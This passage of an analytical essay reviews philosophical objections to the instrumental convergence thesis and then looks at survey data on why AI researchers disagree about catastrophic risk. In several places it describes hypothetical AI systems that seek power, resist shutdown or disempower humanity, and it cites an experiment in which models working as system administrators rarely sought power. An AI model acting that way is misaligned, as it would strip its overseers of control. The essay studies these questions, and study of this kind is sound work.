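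LeCun said in one reply that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous, and that arguing about autonomous machines before anyone had a design for one was like debating the sex of angels. That reply is now out of date, because companies sell systems that carry out long tasks on their own. But in the experiment that had leading models work as system administrators, unprompted power-seeking was rare, which fits LeCun's expectation better than it fits a simple reading of Russell's example.

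By 2023 Bengio was warning publicly about catastrophic risks from AI. He had understood instrumental convergence since at least 2019, when he summarised both sides of the argument, so learning the concept can't be what made him more outspoken.

### Philosophical objections to instrumental convergence

LeCun accepted Russell's derivation and questioned its relevance. Several philosophers have challenged the thesis itself.

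Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* begins by distinguishing what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, yet few try to become billionaires, because trying would require giving up too much and would probably fail. To find out what an agent with unknown goals would pursue, Gallow assigns every possible outcome a random value, favouring none in advance, and works out which action has the highest expected value.

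With two actions, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other, however one describes them. With three or more, they tend to favour actions that leave less to chance. Averaging over many possible outcomes pulls an action's expected value towards the middle, so an action with one certain outcome is more often the best or the worst. For instance, the expected value of an action with four equally likely outcomes varies half as much as that of an action with one certain outcome.

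Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires and a bias towards choices that lead to more choices. For example, if an agent sees five prizes, one a day, and can take only one, the first prize is its favourite one time in five, so four times in five it will wait. The second bias is not the same as a preference for staying alive and gaining power, though the two may look alike. An agent with random desires is likely to choose a round of Russian roulette, after which survivors may choose again, over a safe option that ends the game.

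None of these biases makes any particular act likely. An agent with thousands of options may be slightly more likely to eliminate humanity than to do something harmless, and still be very unlikely to do either. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes even the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

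Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, allows that power is useful and asks how much of it an agent would pursue. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Humanity would permanently lose control only if AI systems wanted power so much that they would accept that outcome to get it. A system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but that wouldn't lead to such a drastic outcome. Thorstad argues that the known cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal are far too mild to show that this extreme kind of misalignment is likely, and that many involve very simple systems.

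He also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which many people cite as proof that AI systems will resist shutdown. Roughly, it is based on counting the ways to shuffle rewards among the situations an agent can end up in. If one of four final situations is "off", then "off" gets the best reward in only a quarter of the shuffles, so most shuffles favour staying on.

Thorstad replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and three other states remain, then by the same counting the agent goes to Dreamland 97% of the time. Either designers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or counting states is a poor guide to what a trained system will do. He points out that people don't become more likely to commit crimes as the number of possible crimes grows.

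In the best reply, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concedes much of this. He defines an agent's power as the range of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that it can bring about. He proves that if one position leaves open everything another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose it. But most real choices give up some abilities to gain others, and then the thesis that agents pursue power by default often predicts nothing. An agent that is content with nearly any outcome wants the power to prevent the few bad ones, while an agent that dislikes nearly every outcome wants the power to bring about the few good ones. Unless we know which kind of agent it is, we can't tell which option gives it more of the power it wants.

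The exception is absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would get whatever it values most, so no position could be better for it, and nearly absolute power would be almost as good. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis predicts behaviour much better for a system with a good chance of controlling almost everything than for one surrounded by rivals, which would have to take risks and give up things like a quiet life to seek power. He doesn't defend the whole case for catastrophe and considers it unclear whether alignment will be hard.

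Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, concede less. They object that Gallow mostly analyses single decisions, whereas dangerous behaviour would unfold over many. This is only partly fair, because he derives the biases towards keeping desires and towards further choices from analysing sequences of decisions. Their stronger point is that if a system is far more capable than people, disempowering them might be easy as well as very useful, particularly for a goal with no natural end, such as maximising pleasure. They give the same answer to Sharadin, who argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that extreme power generally serves a goal no better than a moderate amount.

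Gallow anticipated the argument about cost. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so saying that taking over would cost little assumes something about the agent's desires. The agent might, for example, dislike taking time away from calculating the digits of pi. This reply works for a goal chosen at random, but companies train systems to get difficult things done in the world, which may make such aversions to effort less common. Training also teaches systems a lot about what people want, which favours Thorstad's view. Decision theory can't settle which effect is stronger, because that depends on how training works.

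### What the objections would do to an estimate

If Thorstad is right, two steps in the usual argument have less support. The first is that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look good enough to use. The second is that some misaligned systems will seek power over people in harmful ways. Suppose a researcher gives each step 60% and then, persuaded by Thorstad, lowers both to 20%. The probability that both hold falls from 36% to 4%, so the part of her catastrophe estimate that depends on them shrinks to a ninth of its size. If her total estimate was 20%, half from power-seeking AI and half from war or misuse, it would fall to about 11%. A colleague whose 20% came entirely from power-seeking AI would drop to about 2%.

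The objection doesn't justify putting the probability of catastrophe at zero, because a conclusion can be true even if an argument for it fails. Gallow's result doesn't justify zero either. He rejects the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, but someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance may reject that claim too. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power is more than enough to worry about.

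Tarsney's result makes the estimate depend on how likely a single system is to get close to controlling everything, which none of the surveys covered. Two researchers could understand instrumental convergence equally well, but one who expects many AI systems of similar strength should give it little weight, while one who expects a single system to pull far ahead should give it a lot.

### Who misunderstands whom?

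Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the safety literature, while 55% of ESPAI respondents in 2023 attributed concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. With 671 answers, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so this was probably the majority view among researchers willing to answer.

Both explanations can be partly true, because the ESPAI question was about people's concerns in general and Field wrote about experts. A researcher might reasonably believe both that the public gets its fears from films and that her colleagues are unfamiliar with Omohundro's work.

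Neither misunderstanding of AI research nor unfamiliarity with the safety literature explains well why researchers disagree with one another. If worry came from misunderstanding AI research, the most accomplished researchers should worry much less than the rest, but ESPAI respondents with more than 10,000 citations were almost as likely as others to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Specialists in the 2021 and 2026 surveys also disagreed much more than we would expect if scepticism came from not knowing the safety literature.

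Social scientists have tested similar explanations in older disputes. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) measured scientific literacy and numeracy among 1,540 American adults and found that opinion on climate change divided most sharply along cultural lines among those with the highest scores. Those people were not the most concerned about climate change, as would be expected if people were unconcerned because they didn't understand the science. Higher scores also went with less concern about nuclear power.

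The kind of knowledge matters, however. Jing Shi and colleagues (2016) found that people in six countries who knew more about the causes of climate change were more concerned about it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence is closer to this kind of specific knowledge than to general scientific literacy, so the result somewhat supports Field's explanation.

Genetically modified food shows a different pattern. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2019) found that its strongest opponents scored lowest on a test of scientific knowledge but rated their own understanding highest. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) found that Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided over climate change, human evolution and stem cell research. They found little sign of political or religious division over modified food. Knowledge seems to divide people mainly on subjects already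 tied to a group identity.

If something similar happens among AI researchers, learning about instrumental convergence might raise the estimates of those who see AI as an agent and lower the estimates of those who see it as a tool, who would now have a specific argument to reject. In a sample with equal numbers of both, a correlation of .3 in one group and −.3 in the other could produce an overall correlation near zero, even though the concept mattered in both groups. Researchers could check for this by calculating the correlation separately for each group.

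The analogy is limited because these studies surveyed members of the public, most of whom know far less about climate science than an AI researcher knows about AI. The climate tests also have correct answers, since scientists agree on the main causes of climate change, but nobody has a correct catastrophe estimate to compare with. Still, the finding about modified food is a reason to replace Field's self-ratings with a test. The test would ask respondents to choose the correct statement of instrumental convergence from several plausible ones, then ask whether they believe it.
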